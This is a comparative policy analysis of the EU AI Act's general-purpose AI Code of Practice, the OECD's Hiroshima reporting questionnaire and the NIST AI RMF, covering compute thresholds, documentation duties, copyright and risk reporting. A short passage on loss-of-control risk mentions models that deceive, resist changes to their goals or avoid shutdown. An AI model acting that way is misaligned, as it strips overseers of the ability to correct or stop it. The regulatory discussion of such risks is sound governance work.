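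| AI system | AI Act, Article 3(1) | A machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| AI system | NIST framework | An engineered or machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, with some autonomy |

In the Hiroshima text, "advanced AI system" includes foundation models, so the text has no equivalent to the AI Act's distinction between models and systems. The words "most advanced" also put the term closer to the Act's models with systemic risk than to general-purpose models as a whole. In practice the OECD welcomes a much wider group, and the organisations that pledged to report under version 2.0 include Zalando, an online retailer, and RATP, the Paris public transport operator.

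The two definitions of "AI system" also differ in borderline cases. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) gives the example of an email router that only looks for keywords in the subject line, which is probably not an AI system under the Act because it infers very little. The NIST definition does not require inference, so it could arguably cover the same router.

### What brings a developer into scope

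The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test for which models count as general-purpose under EU rules. A model meets the test if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computing power. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets the test but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing well, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold may qualify. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

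The threshold is low by the standards of frontier models. When the guidelines came out, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

The higher tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large training run, and the two weeks can begin before the run does.

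Whether a model reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold depends partly on which computing counts. If a company generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing used for all 100. It leaves out model evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation). A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

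A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model does not belong in the higher tier. The provider bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting the tier's duties while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count in its favor, because a well-protected model still has the risks that the safeguards address.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter worried that the threshold would come to cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and called on the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. If the threshold stays where it is, a Model Report will no longer show that a model is among the most capable.

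Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. The European Commission excludes models from this exemption if their licences forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. It also excludes models that providers charge for in some indirect ways, such as offering the model only on their own website with paid advertisements.

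The AI Act covers providers of models available in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Under the Hiroshima framework, the OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in a jurisdiction that is an OECD member, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. (The partnership is abbreviated GPAI, which EU documents use for general-purpose AI.) China is in none of these groups, so a developer based there could have to provide full documentation under the EU rules but be unable to file a Hiroshima report.

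Eligible organisations need not have trained a model, and the three roles in version 2.0 correspond roughly to roles in the AI Act:

| Hiroshima role | Closest role in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Application developer | Provider of an AI system |
| Deployer | Deployer |

A company can hold more than one role under either regime, but the EU Code concerns only the first row. The NIST framework has no qualifying criteria, and an organisation can apply it to as many of its systems as it likes.

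### Which risks count

A systemic risk under the AI Act must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Unfair lending decisions by one bank's software would not qualify, although they are a standard example of harmful bias under the NIST framework.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics to aim for in a trustworthy system: safety; validity and reliability; security and resilience; transparency and accountability; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control. An organisation must work out for itself which harms follow when one is missing. NIST's Generative AI Profile is easier to compare with the EU and Hiroshima texts because it names twelve risks. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct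 names seven risks under its first action.

In the table below, "must assess" marks the four risks that every signatory of the EU safety chapter has to examine for each model with systemic risk. "Consider" marks examples that signatories draw on when they list other possible risks, of which they keep only those that turn out to be systemic.

| Risk | EU Code | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | NIST Generative AI Profile |
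|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Must assess | Named | Named |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Must assess | Named | Named, under information security |
| Loss of human control | Must assess | Partly: models that copy themselves or train others | Not named |
| Manipulation of beliefs or behaviour | Must assess | Partly: disinformation | Partly: information integrity |
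| Bias and discrimination | Consider | Named | Named |
| Privacy | Consider | Named | Named |
| Hateful, violent or abusive content | Consider | Not named | Named, as two risks |
| Environmental harm | Consider | Not named | Named |
| Over-reliance on AI or emotional attachment to it | Partly: public mental health | Not named | Named |
| Confabulation | Only as a source of other risks | Not named | Named |
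| Intellectual property | Copyright chapter | Only in action 11 | Named |
| Faulty third-party components or data | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Chain reactions across a city or sector | Only as a feature of systemic risk | Named | Not named |
| Concentration of power | Consider | Not named | Not named |

For frontier developers, the largest gap between the EU Code and the NIST framework concerns loss of control. The Code's definition covers a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down, whether because of deception, resistance to changes in its goals or self-improvement. The closest NIST provision is MANAGE 2.4, on mechanisms to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. A company could satisfy MANAGE 2.4 with a working off switch without testing whether a model would try to avoid being shut down.

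The harms that the NIST Profile covers and the EU Code does not are mostly everyday ones. For example, the Profile covers a chatbot that invents court cases, but a signatory of the EU Code would consider the inventions only as a possible cause of systemic risk. A mapping that pairs the two documents on "confabulation" should therefore label the relation as partial.

### When a report falls due

Most EU deadlines depend on when a model is released or changed. A signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days and review the framework at least every twelve months.

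The Model Report is due by release, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. After release, the signatory must update the report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because of a serious incident or better testing methods. If the signatory chooses to change the model in a way that requires updating the report, such as by giving the model new tools, it must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market.

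There is also a fixed interval. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless:

- the model has not changed in any relevant way since the last report;
- a more capable model will replace it within a month;
- it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that already qualifies as a safe reference, for every systemic risk identified.

The last exception applies only if the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raises no materially different risk scenario. It can save a company with many similar releases a good deal of work.

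The Hiroshima framework's rules require participants to submit a new report at least every twelve months, whereas the OECD's launch announcement only invited them to update their reports. The OECD may request further submissions in between. The penalty for letting a report lapse is removal from the list of participants. Because the annual deadline doesn't depend on model launches, a company that launches a new model the day after it files could go almost a year without describing it.

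The NIST framework has no deadlines. Under GOVERN 1.5, an organisation plans ongoing monitoring and periodic reviews and decides how often to hold the reviews. Monthly and yearly reviews both fit that subcategory, so it is a weak match for the EU's six-monthly update.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 97 (on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site) also exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

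The European Commission draws the consequence for models that do affect outsiders. It treats a general-purpose model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to serving third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Three cases show how far this reaches:

- A laboratory that runs experiments on a new model has not placed it on the market.
- An employer that uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU probably has, because the screening affects their rights.
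- A developer whose engineers use an unreleased model to write code for a product sold in the EU is in between. It could claim that the model is convenient but not essential, since people could write the code instead. That argument gets weaker as the share of work done by the model grows.

A company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and its safety framework must take account of models it is developing or using. Signatories also run lighter evaluations during development. But the Model Report is tied to market placement, so the AI Office may know about a large model long before it receives a full account of the model's risks. If the model never goes on the market, the Code sets no date for that account.

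The Hiroshima Code of Conduct covers development before release, so a company can describe how it handles internal models, but it can also describe only its general procedures without mentioning those models. The NIST framework does not distinguish between internal and external use, and the inventory of AI systems in GOVERN 1.6 includes internal tools as well as products. NIST's text therefore covers internal models most fully, but outsiders do not see the results.

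### Fine-tuning another company's model

A company that modifies an existing model, for example by training it further on its own data, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's guidelines set this test in July 2025. In May 2025, White & Case had written that nobody knew how much fine-tuning turns a model into a new one under the Act.

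If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold for the second company is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, because the original is a model with systemic risk. That threshold is six times lower, so the company has a good reason to ask for the original figure.

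Two companies' combined training compute can also cross the systemic-risk threshold when neither company's share would alone. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modification took 4 × 10²⁴, which is over the one-third threshold for modifiers. The Commission counts the training behind existing weights that a new model builds on, so the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The modified model would be presumed to have systemic risk although the original was not.

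A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider in this way as exceptional, and most fine-tuning will fall well short of making a company a provider.

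A compute test is weak because a small amount of training can greatly change a model's risk. Removing a model's safeguards may take very little training, yet it could alter the risk far more than a long training run on medical records. The general criterion would cover this, since it includes a significant change in systemic risk, but a company that checked only the one-third figure would miss it. The EU Code addresses part of the problem by listing vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among the factors the original provider considers when it identifies risks.

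When the original provider fine-tunes a model itself, the result is still the same model. For fine-tuning through an online interface, where the customer supplies the data and the provider keeps the weights, the European Commission decides case by case who made the modification. It treats control of the weights as an important factor.

The Hiroshima and NIST frameworks set no such threshold. A firm that fine-tunes a model could fill in the Hiroshima questionnaire as a model developer or an application developer, and the OECD's launch announcement gives no compute test for choosing between them. Under the NIST framework, the firm manages the risks of the resulting system. MANAGE 3.2 covers monitoring of the pre-trained models the firm builds on, however much it changed them.

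### One firm under the three regimes

A hypothetical company based in Canada has signed the whole EU Code. In one year it releases two models in the EU, a large one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a small one trained separately with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It builds four products on them: a chatbot, a coding assistant, a customer-service tool and a tool for screening CVs. Halfway through the year it gives the large model new tools, which requires an update to the Model Report. The company has no serious incidents and does not need to publish summaries of its safety framework or Model Report.

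| Subject | EU regime | Hiroshima framework | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 safety framework, 1 copyright policy | 1 report | 1 set of governance records |
| Large model | 1 notification, 1 set of documentation, 1 training summary, 1 Model Report, 1 update | none | none |
| Small model | 1 set of documentation, 1 training summary | none | none |
| Four products | none under the rules for general-purpose models | none | 4 sets of records |
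| **Total** | **9** | **1** | **5** |
| Sent to a public body without a request | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The company sends four of the EU documents to the Commission without being asked: the notification, the safety framework, the Model Report and its update. It publishes the training summaries and keeps the remaining documents available on request, although it must give part of the model documentation to downstream providers. The NIST total is based on the company keeping records for each product, and would rise to seven if the company also treated each model as a system.

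The totals also change for different reasons. If the company dropped two products, only the NIST figure would fall. If it trained a third large model from scratch, the EU figure would rise by at least four (a notification, documentation, a training summary and a Model Report), while the Hiroshima figure would stay at one. Further training of the existing large model would lead to updates, even if the company renamed the model.

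The EU count would be less certain if the small model were distilled from the large one. The European Commission acknowledges that distillation makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it generally treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. The CV-screening tool would need further documents either way, because the EU Code does not cover the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

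## Documenting the model

The Canadian company in the last example had to keep one set of documentation for each of its two models. The EU Code specifies the contents of each set almost field by field. The Hiroshima questionnaire has six main questions on transparency, and the NIST framework leaves the contents to the organisation. All three cover many of the same facts about a model, so a crosswalk by subject would show many matches. They differ far more in how exact the answers must be and who can read them.

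### The EU transparency chapter

The transparency chapter, as the European Commission published it, has one commitment with three measures:

- Measure 1.1 is to document the model by the time it goes on the market and update the record when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model.
- Measure 1.2 is to publish contact details for requests, give downstream providers their part of the record, and answer requests from them and from the AI Office.
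- Measure 1.3 is to check the record's quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended changes.

Signatories can fill in the Model Documentation Form or record the same information in their own format. They must keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, even if they withdraw the model sooner.

The *Model Documentation Form* has 37 items in eight groups, counting different levels of detail on the same fact as one item. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, member states' authorities, or downstream providers.

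| Group | Contents | Items | For downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Names, release dates, proof of authenticity, any earlier model it modifies | 6 | 5 |
| Model properties | Architecture, design, input and output types, number of parameters | 5 | 4 |
| Distribution and licences | Channels, licence, other available assets such as code or data | 3 | 3 |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable systems, integration, hardware, software | 6 | 6 |
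| Training process | Main stages and techniques, reasons for design choices | 2 | 0 |
| Data | Types, provenance, selection, quantity, scope, curation, checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | 8 | 3 |
| Computing power | Training time, amount of computation, how the provider measured it | 3 | 0 |
| Energy | Energy for training, computation for running the model, methods of measurement | 4 | 0 |
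| **Total** | | **37** | **21** |

Through the EU Code's Model Documentation Form, the AI Office can obtain 34 of the 37 items and national authorities can obtain 33. The three items that neither can obtain cover integration, hardware and software, which only matter to companies building on the model. The recommended lengths of the written answers total about 3,000 words, so the form gives an outline of a model rather than a full technical file.

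Downstream providers should receive their 21 items without having to ask. Authorities receive information only when the AI Office requests it, for itself or for a national authority. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task. The Code's main example is a national authority checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model.

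Four quantities have different levels of precision for different readers. For an invented model, the least precise answers that the form allows would be:

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 billion parameters | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| 18 trillion tokens of training data | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | nothing |
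| 110 days of training | 1 × 10² days, plus the days of use for each type of chip | 3 to 6 months | nothing |
| 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | nothing |

A crosswalk row reading "training compute: reported to authorities" would be accurate but would omit that national authorities receive only the order of magnitude of the figure.

### What downstream providers can request

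The form has no field for known limitations. The closest item covers intended uses, where the provider may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. A provider that describes the intended uses can complete the item without naming anything the model does badly.

Under Measure 1.2 of the EU Code, a downstream provider can request any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product, or to meet its own duties under the AI Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. It can still protect its trade secrets and confidential business information.

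A company that wants to build a legal research tool can find the model's architecture type, licence type and maximum input size in the form, but it has to ask how often the model invents court cases. This suits an experienced buyer, but a small firm may not know which weaknesses to ask about. Many developers publish a model card, a short public description of a model and its limits, which can fill this gap. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. For models with systemic risk, test results also go into the Model Report, which is sent to the AI Office and not to the downstream provider.

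### The public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires a public summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the format, with sections on general information, data sources and data processing. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not material that a model looks up while answering a user.

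The amount of detail depends on the source:

| Source of data | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others |
| Data under commercial licence from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and the type of content (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
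| The provider's own web crawling | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and a list of the main domain names |
| User data | Whether it used prompts or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market; otherwise a description |

A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name every public text dataset of more than 300 billion tokens.

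For crawled data, the provider lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it scraped. A company that crawled three million domains would list 300,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a start-up with an identical crawl would list only 1,000. A small local newspaper could easily be missing from either list even if its articles are in the training data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell such rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

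The template requires providers to report training data sizes only in very broad bands. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the invented model's 18 trillion tokens would appear as "more than 10 trillion". The template does not require the exact mix of sources, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive. The summary is therefore much more useful to the owner of a large website or a widely copied dataset than to someone trying to judge how heavily a model relies on one kind of material.

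Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model publicly. If further training changes the content, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover.

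The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. The fine for non-compliance can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has built a method for grading published summaries against 242 criteria, on qualities such as completeness, consistency and ease of understanding. It argues that low-quality summaries may breach Article 53. This standard goes further than checking that every field is filled in, and the AI Office has not necessarily adopted it.

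### The copyright chapter

Article 53(1)(c) requires a copyright policy. In the copy of the copyright chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to five measures:

1. Describe the policy in a single document, keep it current and assign responsibility for it. Publishing a summary is encouraged but optional.
2. Respect paywalls and other technical barriers when crawling, and exclude websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale.
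3. Follow robots.txt, the standard file with a website's instructions for crawlers, and other accepted machine-readable opt-outs. Publish information about crawlers and offer rights holders automatic notice of changes.
4. Use proportionate safeguards to stop the model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of use.
5. Name a contact for rights holders, accept complaints electronically and act on them within a reasonable time.

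The second and third measures apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. They do not cover datasets that third parties scraped for their own reasons, although copyright law still applies to those datasets. A signatory can also keep every commitment and still infringe copyright, because the chapter sets out how to show that a policy exists, while the courts decide what the law allows.

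The Hiroshima questionnaire covers much of this ground. Besides the copyright policy and opt-outs discussed earlier, Question 9A offers options on avoiding pirate sites and not breaking technical protections. Question 9B covers limits on infringing output and a contact point for creators. The wording is looser than in the EU measure, which relies on findings by European courts and authorities. The OECD's option refers to sites "determined to engage in large-scale piracy" without specifying who determines it. None of the options covers complaint handling or automatic notices about crawlers. A signatory could truthfully tick most of the boxes, but ticking all of them would not show that a company met the EU measures.

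### The Hiroshima transparency theme

The theme on transparency reporting draws mainly on the third Hiroshima action, on public reporting, along with those on information sharing, governance, standards, and data protection and intellectual property. In version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire it contains questions 15 to 20:

- Question 15 covers whether the organisation publishes reports or technical documentation on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Follow-ups cover the contents, links and frequency of updates.
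- Question 16 concerns how it shares the results of risk evaluations.
- Question 17 is about privacy policies for personal data, prompts and outputs.
- Question 18 is about how it provides information on the sources of its training data, including data annotation.
- Question 19 covers other methods of transparency.
- Question 20 covers published statistics on how people use its systems.

Most of these questions cover whether and how a company informs others, not the information itself. In question 18, a developer can select public documentation, protected sharing, regulatory reporting or several other channels, and then link to anything public. A developer that selects only regulatory reporting has answered the question without naming any source. The list in question 15 covers documentation for "any of your AI products", so a company with a detailed model card for one of its ten models and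 no documentation for the rest can still tick the boxes.

Version 1 of the Hiroshima framework was more open-ended, and in one respect more demanding, because question 3a included how the company reflected significant new releases in its reports. Version 2.0 instead has a tick-box for updates "at or before major product releases". On training data, version 1 had a plain question about whether a company provided information about sources, while version 2.0 gives a choice of channels. Tick-boxes make answers easier to compare across companies, but they also make it easier to answer briefly.

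### NIST provisions on the same facts

The main NIST provisions here are MAP 2.2, on the limits of a system's knowledge, and three in the Measure function. MEASURE 2.8 covers risks to transparency and accountability, MEASURE 2.9 covers explaining and documenting the model, and MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing it.

The Generative AI Profile adds more specific suggestions. Action GV-1.2-001 is to set up policies for documenting the origin and history of training data and generated data, while taking account of the proprietary nature of training methods. MS-2.12-003 is to measure or estimate the environmental impact of training, fine-tuning and deployment, such as energy and water use. MS-2.9-002 is the closest match to the EU form. It lists model details worth documenting, including architecture, data provenance and quality, training algorithms, and the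 model's assumptions and limitations.

That list contains an item on limitations, which the EU form lacks, but none of these actions specifies a unit or level of precision.

### Seven facts about one model

The table below shows how the three regimes treat seven facts about a single model. "Required" applies to a signatory of the EU Code that has placed the model on the EU market. "Asked" means that the Hiroshima questionnaire covers the fact and the OECD will publish the answer. "Suggested" means that the NIST framework or its Profile covers the fact, but the organisation decides how much detail to give and who can read it.

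| Fact | EU regime | Hiroshima framework | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Required: two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities, both on request | Not asked | Not named |
| Data sources | Required: categories for authorities on request and for downstream providers; names of large public datasets and main domains for the public | Asked: through which channels the company informs others, with public links | Suggested: origin and history of the data |
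| Energy use | Required: megawatt-hours for training, two significant figures, for the authorities on request | No figure asked; question 29 concerns research or investment on environmental issues | Suggested: measure or estimate energy and water use |
| Known limitations | Required when a downstream provider needs the information and requests it; no field in the form | Asked: whether public documents cover limitations, with links | Suggested: limits of the system's knowledge |
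| Acceptable uses | Required: the policy if one exists, and about 200 words on intended or restricted uses, for downstream providers and, on request, the authorities | Asked: whether public documents cover appropriate and inappropriate uses, with links | Suggested: intended purposes, and a transparent acceptable use policy |
| Licence | Required: the licence for authorities on request, its type for downstream providers | Not asked | No specific provision for the model's own licence |
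| Input and output types | Required: types for all three readers, maximum sizes for downstream providers | Not asked | Only in general terms, as part of the tasks the system supports |

A provider can enter "N/A" for training energy if it can't estimate the amount because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information, but it must then describe what is missing. For running the model, the form requires the amount of computation for a benchmark task instead of total energy, because energy use also depends on the hardware. The form has no item on water.

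A provider can often reuse its EU documentation to answer Hiroshima questions with little extra writing. If it has published its training-content summary, it can link to it under question 18 and truthfully select both public documentation and regulatory reporting. The EU form's items on data curation, unsuitable sources and bias, about 900 words at the recommended length, cover almost the same subjects as question 7B on data quality and fairness. But the EU answers on unsuitable sources and bias go only to the authorities, while the Hiroshima answer is public, so the provider has to decide what it is willing to publish and rewrite the rest.

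Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire rarely provide the information needed for a field in the EU form. A full answer to question 15 would give the AI Office ticked boxes and links to a model card, with no parameter count, compute figure or energy estimate unless the card happened to include them. Any figures that did match the EU form would come from the linked document rather than the questionnaire itself.

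The G7 questionnaire has no place for compute, licence or input types except in a voluntary comment, and the EU form likewise has no place for usage statistics. Only the EU Code includes a commitment to keep a copyright policy, but question 9A of the G7 questionnaire also covers copyright, whereas version 1 had only a general question about protecting intellectual property. The NIST framework covers the risk of infringing other people's intellectual property in GOVERN 6.1 and MAP 4.1. A mapper should therefore record copyright as required by the EU Code, asked about in the G7 questionnaire and suggested by the NIST framework.

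### Content provenance and labelling

The EU form and the fifth Hiroshima theme both use the word "provenance", but in unrelated provisions. In the EU form, data provenance means the source of the training material, such as web crawling, private datasets or user data. In the Hiroshima theme, provenance concerns whether a person can find out that AI generated a piece of output. The EU form's item on model authenticity doesn't match the Hiroshima theme either, because it records evidence that a model is genuine, such as a cryptographic hash of its files.

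The theme implements the seventh Hiroshima action, on reliable ways to mark and trace AI-generated content. Question 26 covers how users learn that they are dealing with an AI system, for example through a notice, an icon or a spoken statement. One option concerns systems that act for the user by making purchases or sending messages. Question 27 covers marks on the content itself, including visible labels and hidden signals, and tools to detect them. It refers to C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. A follow-up lets companies say whether they have tested their marks against removal or tampering.

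The EU's transparency duties towards users are in Article 50 of the AI Act, not in the Code, so a developer comparing only the Code with the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the EU has no rules on the subject. The NIST Profile covers it in GV-1.2-001, which includes the origin of generated content as well as training data, and under MEASURE 2.8, which suggests tools that record when someone generates, modifies or shares content.

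A developer can answer "yes" to question 27 whether it labels the output of one image generator or marks the output of every product. In its review of the first round of reports, the OECD found that provenance tools remained limited outside some large firms, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The respondents volunteered, so use among developers in general may well be lower.

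### The 2024 comparison and what has changed

In 2024, before either the EU Code or the Hiroshima questionnaire was in use, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, compared documentation guidance across eight frameworks. Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* covered the NIST framework with its Profile, the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, among others. They found that documentation was a common feature but that the texts gave little detail on its form and content, and concluded that there were not yet significant problems in complying with several frameworks at once. According to the Partnership on AI's summary, the documents that came up most often were technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports.

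Howell and Ifayemi made their comparison deliberately broad. They defined documentation as information recorded for an external audience, including regulators, downstream developers and the public, but their table also included the NIST provisions on knowledge limits, model details and environmental impact, which an organisation can follow without sharing its records. They also compared the frameworks with the Partnership's own guidance for model developers. The report is therefore a good guide to the subjects the frameworks covered in 2024, but weak evidence that their requirements were equivalent.

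Howell and Ifayemi expected inconsistencies to appear once the EU and possibly the G7 added detail. The EU has since added a 37-item form and a public template that partly meets their call for priority guidance on documenting datasets. The G7 has added less detail, although Howell and Ifayemi recommended that it specify the form and content of documentation under the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and develop this alongside the EU Code. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire lists the EU Code and the NIST framework among the external frameworks that a respondent may follow, but it doesn't prescribe a model document of its own.

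The Biden order, which required developers to report certain very large models to the Commerce Department, was revoked in January 2025. The voluntary NIST texts are the only American frameworks in the comparison that remain.

So far, the three frameworks differ in detail but do not conflict. A company that completes the EU form can also answer the Hiroshima questions and follow the NIST suggestions, and it can leave the confidential EU fields out of the public questionnaire. The frameworks still lack a common format for reporting the same facts. NIST's templates for public-facing documentation, issued in July 2026, could supply one on the American side, but they are still drafts, and a company using them would still need to add the compute and energy figures that the EU requires for the AI Office.

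## Reporting risk assessments and safeguards

For models with systemic risk, the EU Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to report test results that indicate how dangerous the model is. The Model Documentation Form does not cover these results. The NIST framework and the Hiroshima questionnaire also cover risk assessment, often using the same terms, such as thresholds, red teaming and mitigation, but they let organisations decide much of what the EU Code requires signatories to write down.

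### The Safety and Security Framework

A signatory writes two kinds of document. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company manages systemic risk in all its models, and the Model Report applies that method to a particular model. In the copy of the chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the safety framework includes:

- the trigger points at which the company runs extra, lighter tests, such as a certain amount of training compute;
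- the criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers;
- the safety and security mitigations that each tier calls for;
- an estimate of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead, and how;
- who is responsible for each part of the work, and how the company updates the document.

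A risk tier is a level of risk that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. For example, a company might use two tiers for cyberattacks. A model would reach the first if it made skilled attackers much faster, and the second if it could attack a well-defended company without human help. The company would attach stricter safeguards to the second tier and estimate when a model would reach it, as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

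Signatories must use tiers for the four risks that all of them have to assess. For other systemic risks, they can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, the tests may miss some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. If the invented company's second tier began at a score of 60% on some test, the company might apply the stricter safeguards from 50%.

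Reaching a tier doesn't rule out release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risk again. The same rule covers further development and use of the model, so a company can't wait until launch to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

METR (2025), a non-profit research organisation that tests frontier models, published a public-domain template for the safety framework in August 2025. The template covers the risk assessment process, mitigations, evaluation standards, post-release monitoring, Model Reports and responsibilities. A small developer could start from it but would still have to choose its own tiers.

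### The Model Report

The Model Report covers one model, or several if a reader could not understand the assessment of one without the others.

| Part | What the signatory writes |
|---|---|
| Model and behaviour | Capabilities, training method, versions, past and expected uses, the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's message) |
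| Reasons for going ahead | Why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, what would invalidate the argument, and how the company made the decision |
| Risk assessment | The risks it identified, its estimates of their probability and severity, and the evaluation results |
| Safeguards | Every safety mitigation and its limitations; the security measures and the attackers they should stop |
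| Plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ |
| Outside work | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason there was no external evaluator |
| Wider changes | Anything about the model that alters systemic risk more generally, such as a much more efficient training technique |

The part on what would invalidate the argument is unusual in corporate risk reports. For example, a company might write that its case for release depends on no one being able to cheaply remove the model's safeguards. If a researcher later shows how to remove them cheaply, the company has to update the report.

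The company gives the AI Office its safety framework before release and its Model Report by release. If the AI Office allows a late Model Report, the interim version must still give the reasons for going ahead and the wider changes, and only the supporting detail can come later. The company sends updates to either document within five business days of approving them, with a log of what changed and why. Its yearly review of the safety framework covers any cases where it did not follow its own rules.

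### The same steps under NIST and Hiroshima

The NIST framework follows a similar order. An organisation first determines and documents its risk tolerance, or how much risk it is prepared to bear (MAP 1.5). It then assesses the likelihood and size of each impact (MAP 5.1) and chooses metrics, recording any risks it can't or won't measure (MEASURE 1.1). Next, it decides whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1) and documents whether it will mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the most important risks (MANAGE 1.3). Finally, it documents the residual risks, those that remain for buyers and users (MANAGE 1.4).

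A company could keep these records in a form close to an EU Model Report or in a spreadsheet with one line per risk. The EU chapter has no equivalent to transferring a risk, for instance through insurance or a contract, since a transfer doesn't make a systemic risk smaller for the public.

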